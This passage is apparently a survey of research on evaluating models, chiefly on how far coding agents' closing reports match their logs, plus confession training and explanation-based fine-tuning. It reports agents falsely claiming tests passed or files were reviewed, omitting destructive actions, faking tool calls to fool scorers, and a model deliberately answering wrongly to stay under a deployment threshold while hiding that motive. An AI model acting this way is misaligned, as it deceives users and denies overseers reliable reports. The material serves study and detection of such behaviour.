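| Generated questions that the model got wrong, across five benchmarks | 71–90% | 38–67% | 35–46% |
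| Cases that fitted no group | 37.0% | 60.9% | 77.2% |

ProbeLLM is clearly better at producing questions that the model gets wrong, and the failures it finds are easier to group. Neither measure covers whether the descriptions are accurate. More than a third of the cases had no group and so no description, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet about half did not.

Five computer science students rated the descriptions from 1 to 5 after comparing them with failures from the same groups. The average ratings were 4.3 for faithfulness to the evidence, 4.4 for specificity and 4.5 for usefulness in diagnosis. A description could score well on all three by closely fitting the known failures and still be wrong about new ones. MultiMon used a more demanding test, generating new cases from the description and counting the failures.

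The annotators judged 93.6 per cent of the reference answers to be correct. That is a good result for generated questions, but the remaining errors matter more as models improve. GPT-5.2 got 29 per cent of ProbeLLM's questions wrong, so if 6.4 per cent of the questions had faulty reference answers, these could account for up to 22 per cent of its apparent failures. The failures of better models are also harder to check. ProbeLLM found 16 groups of failures for GPT-3.5 Turbo and only five for GPT-5.2, one of which concerned hyperfine splitting in a type of spectroscopy. Few engineers could tell whether a description of that failure was right.

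### Describing how two models differ

A company choosing between two models may care more about where one does better than the other than about each one's failures. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for such differences word by word. For every word in a large collection of text, it records the context and the probability each model gave the word. A sparse autoencoder then finds recurring kinds of context in which one model consistently gives higher probabilities than the other.

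The results can be very specific, such as the word "were" in phrases like "if you were", or exclamation marks after emotional statements. Larger models predicted archaic spelling and dialect better, and models with additional training for chat did better on some features of conversation. An average would hide such differences. For example, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 had almost the same perplexity per word over the whole collection (9.86 and 9.80).

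Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a label for each group of words, then checked it against the examples. Tjuatja and Neubig still found inaccurate labels, which they rewrote by hand, and they discarded groups that no label described accurately. They judged the method largely by inspecting its results, so the labels are better treated as hypotheses than as findings. A higher probability for a word such as "were" also doesn't show that customers get better answers, which the company would have to test separately.

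### Can people act on the descriptions?

EvalTree shows that a language model can use a description to generate helpful training data, but not that an engineer would repair the model faster with the description than with a list of failed questions. The usefulness ratings for ProbeLLM don't show this either, because the annotators only judged the text. Huang and colleagues improved two models by training them on material that included the failed questions, but that training did not use the descriptions.

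A better test would give one group of engineers the failed cases and another group the same cases with a description. Both groups would predict which new cases the model would fail on, and try to repair it with the same budget. The bank could run a similar test by giving half of its loan officers the sentence about self-employed applicants and comparing how many of the model's errors each half catches. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell whether a fluent description helps people find and fix errors or only makes them more confident that they understand the model.

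Readers may need to see the cases behind even an accurate description. Zeng and colleagues built a tree for Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. GPT-4 ranked unexpectedly low, below much smaller models such as Alpaca 13B, on "Facilitating inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication and engagement across diverse and sensitive contexts". A developer who read only that description, and not the cases, might have tried to make GPT-4 more tactful.

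A moderation tool flagged 19.5 per cent of the prompts in this group as toxic, compared with 4.7 per cent across the whole collection. When one answer was toxic and the other was not, often because the chatbot had refused, voters in this group chose the toxic one 86.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4 was losing votes because it refused requests that its developers wanted it to refuse, so Chatbot Arena's scoring needed fixing rather than GPT-4.

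## Do models report their own failures accurately?

When an agent finishes a task, its user typically reads a closing report of a few sentences. The log contains every file the agent opened and every command it ran, but few people read it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied programming sessions in which agents took a median of 59 actions and made a median of four claims in their closing reports. The user decides from the report whether to accept the work, and an agent that takes over later may rely on it too.

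*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to repair a program whose database lacked some tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the program and got the same errors. The new code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment, a bug the agent found only after the user complained. The agent had changed the code, but when it made its report it had no evidence that the change solved the problem.

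A report can mislead by making a false claim, such as "I tested the classifier on 60 new patients" when those patients came from the training data. It can also leave out something the reader needs to know, such as the fact that the agent deleted the original records. Or it can be too vague to check, as in "The classifier should now work well", which a busy doctor may take for a test result. In one case that Yang and colleagues analysed, an agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and reported that it "should start normally", but it hung when the user tried it.

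*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) identified 6,623 failures in Reddit posts about AI agents. In 10.3 per cent of them, the agent misreported its own actions, but that share covers only the errors that somebody noticed and wrote about. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users. Respondents rated misreported actions as serious but difficult to notice, though only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure.

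### What a closing report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. It contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 actions. Software divided each closing report into claims and matched each claim to at most one action in the log. If *L* is the set of logged actions and *M* is the set of actions that match a claim, then

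$$\text{omission} = 1 - \frac{|M|}{|L|}$$

Across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, average omission was 0.906, meaning that reports mentioned about one in eleven actions on average. This isn't necessarily a fault, because an agent may open a dozen files to find one function, and a report that mentioned every step would be as long as the log.

The researchers also estimated how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. They had a language model list the actions that each report implied, using six broad types such as reading, writing and running commands. Its lists had an average F1 of 0.202 against the real logs, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as recovering about a fifth of the actions.

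The reports scored low mostly because they were short. A report that listed four actions, all correct, would have perfect precision, but its recall would be 4 out of 59 and its F1 only 0.13. The median F1 was 0.143, so the typical report was about as informative as its length allowed.

Reports left out almost as much when the work was good as when it was bad. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A user therefore can't tell from the amount of detail in a report whether the work needs correcting.

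Reports may also describe what the agent planned instead of what it did. For example, if an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs them, a report that lists all three steps matches the plan better than the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent departed from its plan in a session, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log, with a correlation of 0.55.

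Part of this result follows from how the measure is defined, however. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so no report can match the plan better than it matches the log. The correlation therefore overstates the evidence that reports drift towards abandoned plans, though they may well do so.

### How often the claims are wrong

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, but it agreed with a person on only 56 per cent of 99 claims. The model accepted 67 per cent of them and the person accepted 36 per cent, so the researchers drew no conclusion from the model's totals. Checking by hand, they found that one agent had reported "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running any of them. Another had reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project,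 but its log contained no such command.

Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat. One researcher compared each report with the log, and a second verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2 per cent), and 100 of those reports contained two or more. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the log contradicted it or did not fully support it, so some of these claims may have been true. The developers in SWE-chat had volunteered to record their work on public projects, so the rate inside companies could differ.

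To find out what kinds of errors agents make, Yang and colleagues analysed 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then withdrawn or corrected. Some claims belong in more than one row:

| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but had sent the changes to the wrong copy of the project |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
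| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent presented one possible cause of missing sound as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a new version was running properly, but the check concerned the old version |

Overstated success may make up a smaller share of the errors nobody notices than of the errors people catch, because people usually test a program that an agent claims to have fixed but seldom recount the tasks on the agent's list.

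In most of these examples the agent had done real work. The 225 tests passed, and the old version was running properly, so a user who checked only those facts would have found nothing wrong. Correcting a problem took a median of three more messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The means were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer.

### A test of required reading

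The SWE-chat studies used whatever tasks developers set. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) instead asked agents to review a folder of files and report how they had scoped the review, a claim the tasks made easy to check. The five tasks were planning a software team's work, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service for security, reviewing a computing setup and deciding whether a payments service was ready for release.

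The files in each task were short enough for the model to handle all at once, so an agent had no technical reason to skip any. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent's tools had returned at least one line found only in that file. Another language model then compared the agent's final reply and any saved report with the list of unopened files.

Twelve models did the tasks 20 times each, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five. In 67.9 per cent of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. These are the results for some of the models:

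| Model | Incomplete runs | Falsely claimed a full review | Did not disclose the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

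The last three columns show shares of the incomplete runs. Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falsely claims a full review or does not disclose that the review was incomplete. By that standard, 80.4 per cent of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. The rate ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna.

An assessment of a model's failure reports must count omissions as well as false claims. Grok-4.6 had the lowest rate of false claims in the study, but in two thirds of its incomplete runs it left the user unaware that it had skipped files, even though the prompt had asked how it scoped the review.

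Agents that skipped files missed more of the defects that the researchers had planted in each folder. Those that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 per cent and those that admitted a gap missed 76.8 per cent, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had opened every file. But when an agent admitted a gap, its users knew that the review was unfinished and could ask for the rest.

In a further experiment with six of the models, the researchers required agents to divide the work among helper agents. This increased the share of runs in which the agents together opened every file, but between 83 and 100 per cent of the reviews that remained incomplete had misleading reports.

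These rates don't apply to everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the folders demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, and they refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. But they were lenient about what counted as opening a file. In 17.8 per cent of the runs where agents opened every file, the agents covered less than half of the lines, and the researchers counted none of those reports as misleading.

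### When an agent admits that it has failed

Models' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. They compared 61 of the final reports with the record of the work, the finished product and the feedback the coding agent had received.

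Of the 61 reports, 40 claimed that the work was complete, and the records contradicted nine of them. The other 21 described the work as partly unfinished or failed, and the records contradicted none. If the nine contradicted reports had been distributed at random among the 61, all nine would have been claims of completion about 1.6 per cent of the time.

In one of the nine false reports, Qwen3.6 said that its web research agent was complete and validated, and that every citation led to a source. One round earlier, the judge had scored the agent 5 out of 100 on both trial cases and found no matching citations. In most of the other false reports about newly built agents, the models vouched for code that had never been run in its final form.

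The other 31 claims of completion may still have been inaccurate. Wang and colleagues counted a report as unsupported only if existing records contradicted it, and did not count failures that appeared in later tests. An admission also contains less that could be contradicted than a report of success does. Even so, a user with little time would do better to check the claims of success than the admissions.

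### Training a model to confess

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is part of the cause. If the grader sees only a convincing report, an agent may get the same reward whether or not it did the work. A report that admits a gap might even get less. They did not test this explanation, but it suggests that rewarding honesty separately from the quality of the work could help.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. A confession is a second output in which the model assesses its own answer, and the procedure has four steps:

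1. The model answers the user, and the training system scores the answer on correctness, helpfulness, style, safety and other qualities.
2. A system message asks the model for a confession about that answer.
3. The model lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, judges whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

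If the model cheated in its answer, it keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and gains more by admitting it.

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke cheating, broken instructions and invented facts. On average, the chance that the model failed to comply and then did not confess was 4.4 per cent. This wording suggests a share of all answers, not just of violations, which makes the result less impressive. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers break an instruction. If 4.4 per cent of all answers are unconfessed violations, the model fails to confess 44 of the 200, or 22 per cent. If the figure covers only violations, the model fails to confess about nine.

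Almost all the misses occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. The agent that tried to repair the database had judged that its code worked, so it probably would not have confessed. Confessions look more promising for an agent that skips files, since the record of what it opened is still in its input. OpenAI ran its experiment before the required-reading test was published, so it is still unknown whether confessions would help there.

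A model could presumably learn to deceive the judge of its confessions too. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect honesty to be easier. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming task and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the tests with a fake solution, it will earn more reward by faking. If a false denial would also fool the confession judge half the time, the model earns more by confessing as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time. That should be easy, because the model can point to the exact line of code that tricks the tests.

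OpenAI tested this argument with a judge that was bad at counting words. One task was to write a chef's letter in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences that did not have that many words, and the judge often accepted the labels. As training continued, the judge became worse at catching such failures in the answers. The same judge also scored the confessions, but these became more accurate, until they reported nearly all of the model's failures.

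The result is encouraging, but the task is unusually favourable to the argument. Even a poor judge can probably count the words in one sentence once the model has identified it. A confession that the model had misjudged the cause of a software fault would be much harder to verify.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had done nothing wrong, but when it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the instruction it had broken rather than say it was unsure whether it had misbehaved.

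Results appeared to get worse on one test, in which the prompt warned that developers would not deploy the model if it scored above 50 per cent. After giving wrong answers on purpose, the model often admitted that they were wrong but did not say that it was trying to stay below the limit. A developer who read only the confession would miss this motive, which is more worrying than the wrong answers themselves.

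The fixed format has a similar weakness. Barak and colleagues note that a model might honestly report everything the confession requires and still leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI also describes the experiment as small and the method as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not to prevent it.

### Checking a report line by line

Suppose the agent working on the heart-disease classifier sends this closing report: "I removed 14 records with no cholesterol value, retrained the classifier on the other 280 and tested it on 60 new patients. It got 47 right. I did not compare men with women. The classifier is better than before because the incomplete records had confused it, and it is ready for use in the clinic."

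Its log, which is also invented, contains seven actions:

1. Open the patient file, which has 294 records.
2. Remove the records with no cholesterol value, leaving 280.
3. Save the 280 records over the original file.
4. Train the classifier on all 280.
5. Pick 60 records at random from the same file.
6. Test the classifier on those 60, with 47 correct.
7. Save the classifier in the agent's own folder.

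A reader can now take the claims one at a time:

| Claim | Evidence in the log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Removed 14 records | The count fell from 294 to 280 | Supported |
| Retrained on the other 280 | The training command used all 280 | Supported |
| Tested on 60 new patients | All 60 came from the training data | False |
| Got 47 right | The test output was 47 out of 60 | Supported, but only for patients it had trained on |
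| Did not compare men with women | No command separates the results by sex | Supported |
| Better because the incomplete records had confused it | The agent never tested the old classifier | Unsupported |
| Ready for use in the clinic | The agent never ran it on the clinic's system | Unsupported |

The most serious problem may be missing from the table. In its third action, the agent overwrote the original file and lost 14 patients' records, but the report mentions only that it "removed" the records, which could mean it left them out of training. A reader who starts from the report's claims could easily miss this. To find omissions, the reader has to start from the log and ask which actions the user would have wanted to know about.

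That need not take long, because software can search for the most dangerous actions. In SWE-chat, only 0.3 per cent of actions matched a list of hard-to-undo commands, such as deleting a whole folder, or about one for every five sessions. An agent's software could therefore add every such command to the closing report without making it much longer. The list would need to include overwritten files to catch the fault in our example.

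Claims about counts, file names and commands are the easiest to verify, since a reader only has to search the log. One user in the survey by Mittal and colleagues now always reads the list of changed lines before accepting an agent's code, instead of trusting its summary. A claim to have read every file is a little harder to check, because someone has to compare the files in the folder with those the agent opened. The log also shows only that the text reached the model, not that the model used it. A claim such as "I did not compare men with women" is easy to check if the log is complete, but "I changed nothing else" is harder because it covers every action.

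Checking a claim about results often requires a new experiment. Someone would have to train one copy of the classifier with the incomplete records and another without them, then test both on new patients, to find out whether the records had confused it. Finding out whether it is ready for the clinic would require running it there. About a third of the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted concerned outcomes, such as a repaired fault, and a log of actions is often not enough to confirm these. A reader can at least check easily whether the agent ran any test that could have established the result.

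Few people will do this for every report, so Yang and colleagues built a program called FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra. It divides a report into claims and compares each one with the log, guided by the four kinds of problem in their study. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports:

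| Measure, for unfaithful claims | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |

FaithDetector's overall score of 93.06 per cent looks better than either of these figures because it gives equal weight to faithful claims, which are easier to recognise. The program still misses about one unfaithful claim in eight. For example, it correctly rejected an agent's claim that a list used "infinite scroll", when users had to press a button to load more entries. But it also wrongly rejected a claim that installing some software had created a certain file. Installation normally creates that file, but the agent had not checked that it was there.

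Yang and colleagues warn that their own annotations may share some of the detector's errors. They also suggest that agents trained to satisfy such a detector might learn to evade it. They recommend using the detector to help with review, with a person still responsible for decisions such as whether to deploy new software.

A good correction should also say what the agent did accomplish. The agent in our example could have written: "The classifier got 47 out of 60 right on patients from its own training data. I have not tested it on new patients. I overwrote the original file, so you will need a backup to recover 14 records." If the agent had only warned that the results might contain errors, it would have avoided false claims, but the doctor would not have learned what worked or what to do next.

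All these checks depend on a log that the agent can't alter. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, some expected the evaluation's scorer to inspect their transcripts. Smyth and colleagues report that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. An agent that can write to its own log can change it to match a false report, so separate software has to record the agent's actions and store the records where the agent can't reach them.

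## Does training on explanations improve a model?

Suppose the doctor fine-tunes a language model to get a more accurate heart-disease classifier. Ordinary training data would pair each patient's description with a label, such as "no heart disease". She could add a reason to each label: "The chest pain is non-anginal, and exercise brings on no angina." She would not need new patients for this, whereas she would for training on described weaknesses. Each reason also supports the correct label rather than criticising the model's own answers.

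In fine-tuning, a language model learns to predict the target text one token at a time. If the label is one token long and the reason is 40, then 40 of the 41 predictions concern the reason, and the label could get too little attention. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, therefore measure the two errors separately and add them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reason}}$$

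A smaller *λ* gives the reason less weight. Camburu and colleagues had the same problem with e-SNLI, and their best model used a weight of 0.6 for the label's error and 0.4 for the explanation's.

### Where to put the reason

The developer also has to choose where the reason goes, which affects the cost of using the model later:

| Training format | What the model writes in use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
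| Reason, then label | The whole reason before every label | It is slower, and a bad reason can spoil the label |
| Label, then reason | The label, after which it can stop | The reason comes too late to affect the label |
| Label and reason on separate requests | Whichever one the user requests | The two may not match |
| Reason as part of the input | The label | Someone has to supply a reason for every new case |

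Generating 40 extra tokens hardly matters for one patient, but a bank that screened a million applications would have to generate 40 million. Human-written explanations in the input can also leak the label, as those in e-SNLI usually do. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, warn that researchers could mistake the effect of this extra human labelling for an improvement in the model.

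### Early attempts

The first results showed no gain in accuracy from training on explanations. The model that Camburu and colleagues trained on labels alone was right on 84.01 per cent of the sentence pairs in the test. When it also learned to explain each label after choosing it, accuracy was practically the same, at 83.96 per cent. When one network wrote the explanation first and another chose the label from it, accuracy fell to about 81.6 per cent.

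By 2021, according to Hase and Bansal, no study that trained models to write free-text explanations had found an improvement in accuracy on the task itself. They tried putting explanations in the input instead. To avoid revealing the label, their software looked up explanations of earlier, similar cases. This raised accuracy from below 65 per cent to above 95 per cent on an artificial task they had designed, but made no difference on three real datasets, including e-SNLI.

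They suggest that a language model may already have the information in the explanation, or be able to infer it from the input. A model trained on many medical textbooks probably gains little from a sentence about non-anginal chest pain. But it could still gain from a reason that depends on local knowledge, such as the fact that one clinic records blood pressure after exercise.

### Resisting a misleading cue

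An explanation can also help by drawing a model's attention away from the wrong part of the input. In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) deliberately added misleading cues to training data. In one training set, all 500 offensive social media posts mentioned a username and none of the 500 inoffensive posts did. A model could classify every training example correctly by looking for the @ sign, but would then do badly on ordinary posts.

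They fine-tuned GPT-3 on four tasks, with and without human-written reasons before the label. The main cues were the length of the text, the tense of its first verb, whether its first noun was plural, and which of two clusters the text fell into when software grouped the texts by meaning. They then tested the models on data without the planted pattern:

| Task | No cue, labels only | No cue, with reasons | Cue, labels only | Cue, with reasons |
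|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the claim true? | 84.2% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 79.1% |
| Does one sentence entail the other? | 91.6% | 89.2% | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| Is the post offensive? | 79.0% | 75.0% | 67.9% | 70.4% |
| Which sentence makes more sense? | 97.0% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 91.7% |

The last two columns are averages over the cues. Reasons helped most on the first two tasks, where the models trained on labels alone relied heavily on the cues. Without a cue, reasons lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks. The loss averaged 1.75 points for the largest version of GPT-3 but 13.2 points for the smallest, probably because the smallest model wrote poor reasons and then based its labels on them.

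The planted cues were also unrealistically strong, since each matched the label perfectly. When Ludan and colleagues weakened one cue, training with reasons did better than training without reasons only when the correlation between cue and label exceeded about 0.8. A doctor whose data contains only weak coincidences might therefore lose a little accuracy by adding reasons. She might accept that loss if she suspected a strong coincidence, for instance because nearly all her ill patients came from one hospital.

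People may not need to write all 1,000 reasons by hand, which is expensive. GPT-3 wrote the rest when given ten human-written examples and the correct labels. Its reasons raised accuracy by 8.3 points on the claims and 10.1 on the sentence pairs, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human-written ones.

### Reasons from a larger model

Hsieh and colleagues used a large model to write the reasons and a small one to learn from them, a procedure known as distillation. The large model was PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, and the small one was a version of T5 with 220 million. T5 learned to give either a label or a reason, depending on a tag at the start of the input, so in use it could give the label alone. These were its accuracies:

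| Training | e-SNLI | Harder sentence pairs (ANLI) | Common-sense questions | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.4% | 43.6% | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Reason and label in one sequence | 88.9% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Reason and label on separate requests | 89.5% | 49.6% | 63.3% | 65.5% |

Training T5 to give the label and the reason in response to separate requests worked best on all four datasets, although only the gain on ANLI was large. Training it to give the reason and then the label in a single sequence worked slightly worse than training on labels alone on two of the datasets. T5 also needed fewer examples when it was trained on reasons as well as labels. With an eighth of e-SNLI, it did better than it had with only the labels from the whole dataset.

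In the paper's best-known comparison, a larger T5, with 770 million parameters, beat PaLM on ANLI. T5 had trained on thousands of examples of the task, while PaLM had only a few in its prompt, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. The comparison is still the relevant one for a bank that needs one narrow task done cheaply.

### The same words in the wrong order

Hsieh's results don't show what T5 learned from the reasons. It might have learned to reason, picked up useful vocabulary, or benefited from having more text to predict. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested these possibilities with three small models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. One question asks whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could throw a baseball faster. The reason, written by the larger model Mistral 7B, is that bodybuilders are typically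 stronger. In some of the training data, the researchers shuffled the words of each reason.

Averaged over the three models and three datasets, accuracy was 64.9 per cent with labels alone. With reasons it was:

| Reasons in the training data | Before the label | After the label |
|---|---|---|
| In normal order | 69.9% | 73.2% |
| With the words shuffled | 32.7% | 72.0% |

The small models did better when trained with reasons after the label than with reasons before it, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They therefore did not need to write out any reasoning at inference time to benefit from it. Shuffling the words after the label reduced the gain by only about one point, so 86 per cent of it remained even though the text no longer made sense.

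Putting shuffled words before the label sharply reduced accuracy, because the model had to produce a jumble before it could answer. On the baseball question's dataset, where every question has two options, accuracy fell to 33 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The model probably never reached a usable answer in many cases.

The words still had to be relevant. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced a growing share of them with a meaningless mask token, keeping the text the same length. When the reason came after the label, the gain remained until they masked more than 60 per cent of the words. Beyond that, accuracy fell to the level of training on labels alone, so extra length alone did not help. Keeping only the words that had most influenced a model's answer gave 74.2 per cent accuracy, slightly more than using the full reasons.

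They also put up to a few dozen empty tokens before the label to test whether extra computation alone would help. GPT-2's accuracy rose up to about 11 tokens, then levelled off and later fell. It was always lower than with real reasons.

A likely explanation is that words such as "strength" and "throw" connect the question to the answer. A model that is trained to predict them after "bodybuilder" gets more information from each example than the label alone provides, even if the words don't form a sentence.

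### Scoring conversations

*Regularization Through Reasoning* (Shah, Cogill and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations on a different kind of task, rating conversations. The model scored how natural a reply sounded, how fully it dealt with the request, and how well it stayed on topic. The conversations came from six collections, including chatbot sessions, questions about Amazon products and film dialogue.

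Three language models scored each conversation with four different prompts, giving 12 scores and 12 explanations. The researchers averaged the scores, and one of the models merged the explanations into a single text. They then fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 10,000 conversations from each collection, with and without the explanations, and tested it on another 5,000.

They report that explanations improved the results for all 18 combinations of collection and quality. In their detailed figures, which come from models that had gone through the training data once, the mean squared error (the average of the squared gaps between predicted and reference scores) fell in 17 of the 18. It was unchanged for the naturalness of CoQA, a collection of question-and-answer conversations.

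In tests on collections other than the one a model was trained on, they acknowledged one exception. With explanations, a model trained on chatbot replies that people had preferred became worse at judging whether film dialogue sounded natural, and its error rose from 0.0176 to 0.0226. Their tables contain four more such cases, but explanations improved the model in the other 85 of 90 comparisons, which is still a strong result.

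Most of the reference scores came from language models, so a lower error could simply mean that Mistral had become better at imitating those models. The best evidence against this comes from a separate set of 500 conversations that two human experts had scored identically. Explanations lowered the error on this set in all 18 comparisons.

Shah and colleagues then replaced the explanations with random words, using a mixture of the six collections and the naturalness score. Random words from a dictionary helped little, and on several collections they were no better than scores alone. Random words taken from the real explanations helped more, and gave about 35 per cent of the real explanations' improvement on average over the six collections. On the human-scored conversations they did almost as well as the real explanations, with an error of 0.0118 compared with 0.0117.

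The researchers think the random words act as noise that keeps the model from memorising its training examples. This fits their finding that models trained on scores alone often got worse after the first pass through the data, while those trained with explanations did not. But noise can't account for the whole effect, because dictionary words would then have worked as well as words from the explanations.

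Most of the benefit came from the first 25 to 50 words of an explanation, which usually contained an overall verdict. Some of the gain may therefore come from repeating the score in a more informative form, for example by calling a reply robotic.

Shah and colleagues also found that training with explanations kept the model less certain until the last layer, which they interpret as more thorough deliberation. Wadhwa and colleagues, by contrast, found that training GPT-2 with reasons made it confident of the right label at earlier layers. The models and tasks were different, but accuracy rose in both studies, so neither pattern is good evidence of deliberation.

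### Content or length?

To show that the content of explanations improves a model, a study should include three controls. It should train one copy on irrelevant or shuffled reasons, make these as long as the real ones, and give all the copies the same amount of computation. The early e-SNLI experiments and the main comparisons by Hsieh and colleagues had none of these. Three of the studies replaced the reasons with something else:

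| Study | Replacement for the real reasons | Share of the gain that remained | Same length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa and colleagues | The same reason with its words shuffled, after the label | 86% | Yes |
| Shah and colleagues | Random words from all the explanations | 35% | Not stated |
| Ludan and colleagues | Another example's reason for the same label | 28% | On average |

The tasks and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but the pattern is plausible. The model kept most of the gain when the words came from the same case, even in the wrong order, but lost about two thirds or more of it when they came from other cases, even as a proper sentence. The doctor should therefore care more about whether a reason mentions the facts that matter for this patient than about how well it reads. This applies only to reasons placed after the label, because word order matters a great deal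 when the model has to write the reason before the label.

Equal computation is harder to arrange. Training on shuffled reasons takes as much computation as training on the originals, but training on labels alone takes less, so a fair study would also train the labels-only model for longer. The extra training probably would not have changed the results much, because Wadhwa and colleagues trained each model until it stopped improving, and Shah and colleagues' models got worse with longer training on scores alone.

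A buyer would also want a control that costs the same. If a cardiologist can label five patients in the time it takes to explain one, the fair comparison for 1,000 explained cases is several thousand labelled ones. Explanations from a language model are cheap enough to make this less of a concern, although someone still has to check that they are medically correct.

All these models are small or old by current standards, so it is hard to predict the effect on a larger one. The gains may be smaller if a more capable model has already learned what the reasons contain, but the largest GPT-3 gained the most resistance to misleading cues.

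### More accurate, but not necessarily faithful

A model that becomes more accurate after training on reasons may still write unfaithful ones, which matters if its developer plans to show them to users. A model trained on shuffled reasons placed after the label is about as accurate as one trained on proper sentences, but if a user asked it to continue past the label, it would write a jumble that nobody would take for an account of its decision. The other model's fluent sentences would look much more convincing, but its gain in accuracy is no better evidence that they are faithful.

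Distillation adds another difficulty, because the small model learns to imitate a different model's reasons. If PaLM justified its answers by the area of a room, T5 will learn to mention the area too, even if it reached its own answer by a shortcut. Ludan and colleagues state that they use reasons only as a training signal and do not claim that the reasons explain the model faithfully.

A model's explanations can become more correct while its labels become less accurate. When the e-SNLI model chose the label first, about 35 per cent of its explanations for correctly labelled pairs were right. The best version that explained first was slightly less accurate, but about 64 per cent of its explanations were right. A developer who wants explanations for users has to test them separately from the model's accuracy, for instance with the counterfactual predictions described earlier.

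### Describing a behaviour to keep it from spreading

A sentence about behaviour can also go in the prompt during training, where it can have almost the opposite effect. Suppose a bank wants to fine-tune a chatbot on old customer service conversations in which the staff were knowledgeable but rude. It could add "You are rude to customers" to the prompt of every training example and remove the sentence before using the chatbot, hoping that the chatbot will learn what the staff knew without becoming rude.

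Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this idea by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model carried both habits over to other subjects. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the prompt was removed, but still often used capitals. It learned the capitals less well than usual, though this side effect did not appear in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

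Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, for example by expressing hostility to humans. In another experiment, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this wider misbehaviour, although the model still wrote insecure code.

There is good evidence here that the meaning of the sentence matters. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a very similar one that only mentioned writing code did not. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals. Prompts that relied on this kind of invented association had the protective effect only after the model had learned the association.

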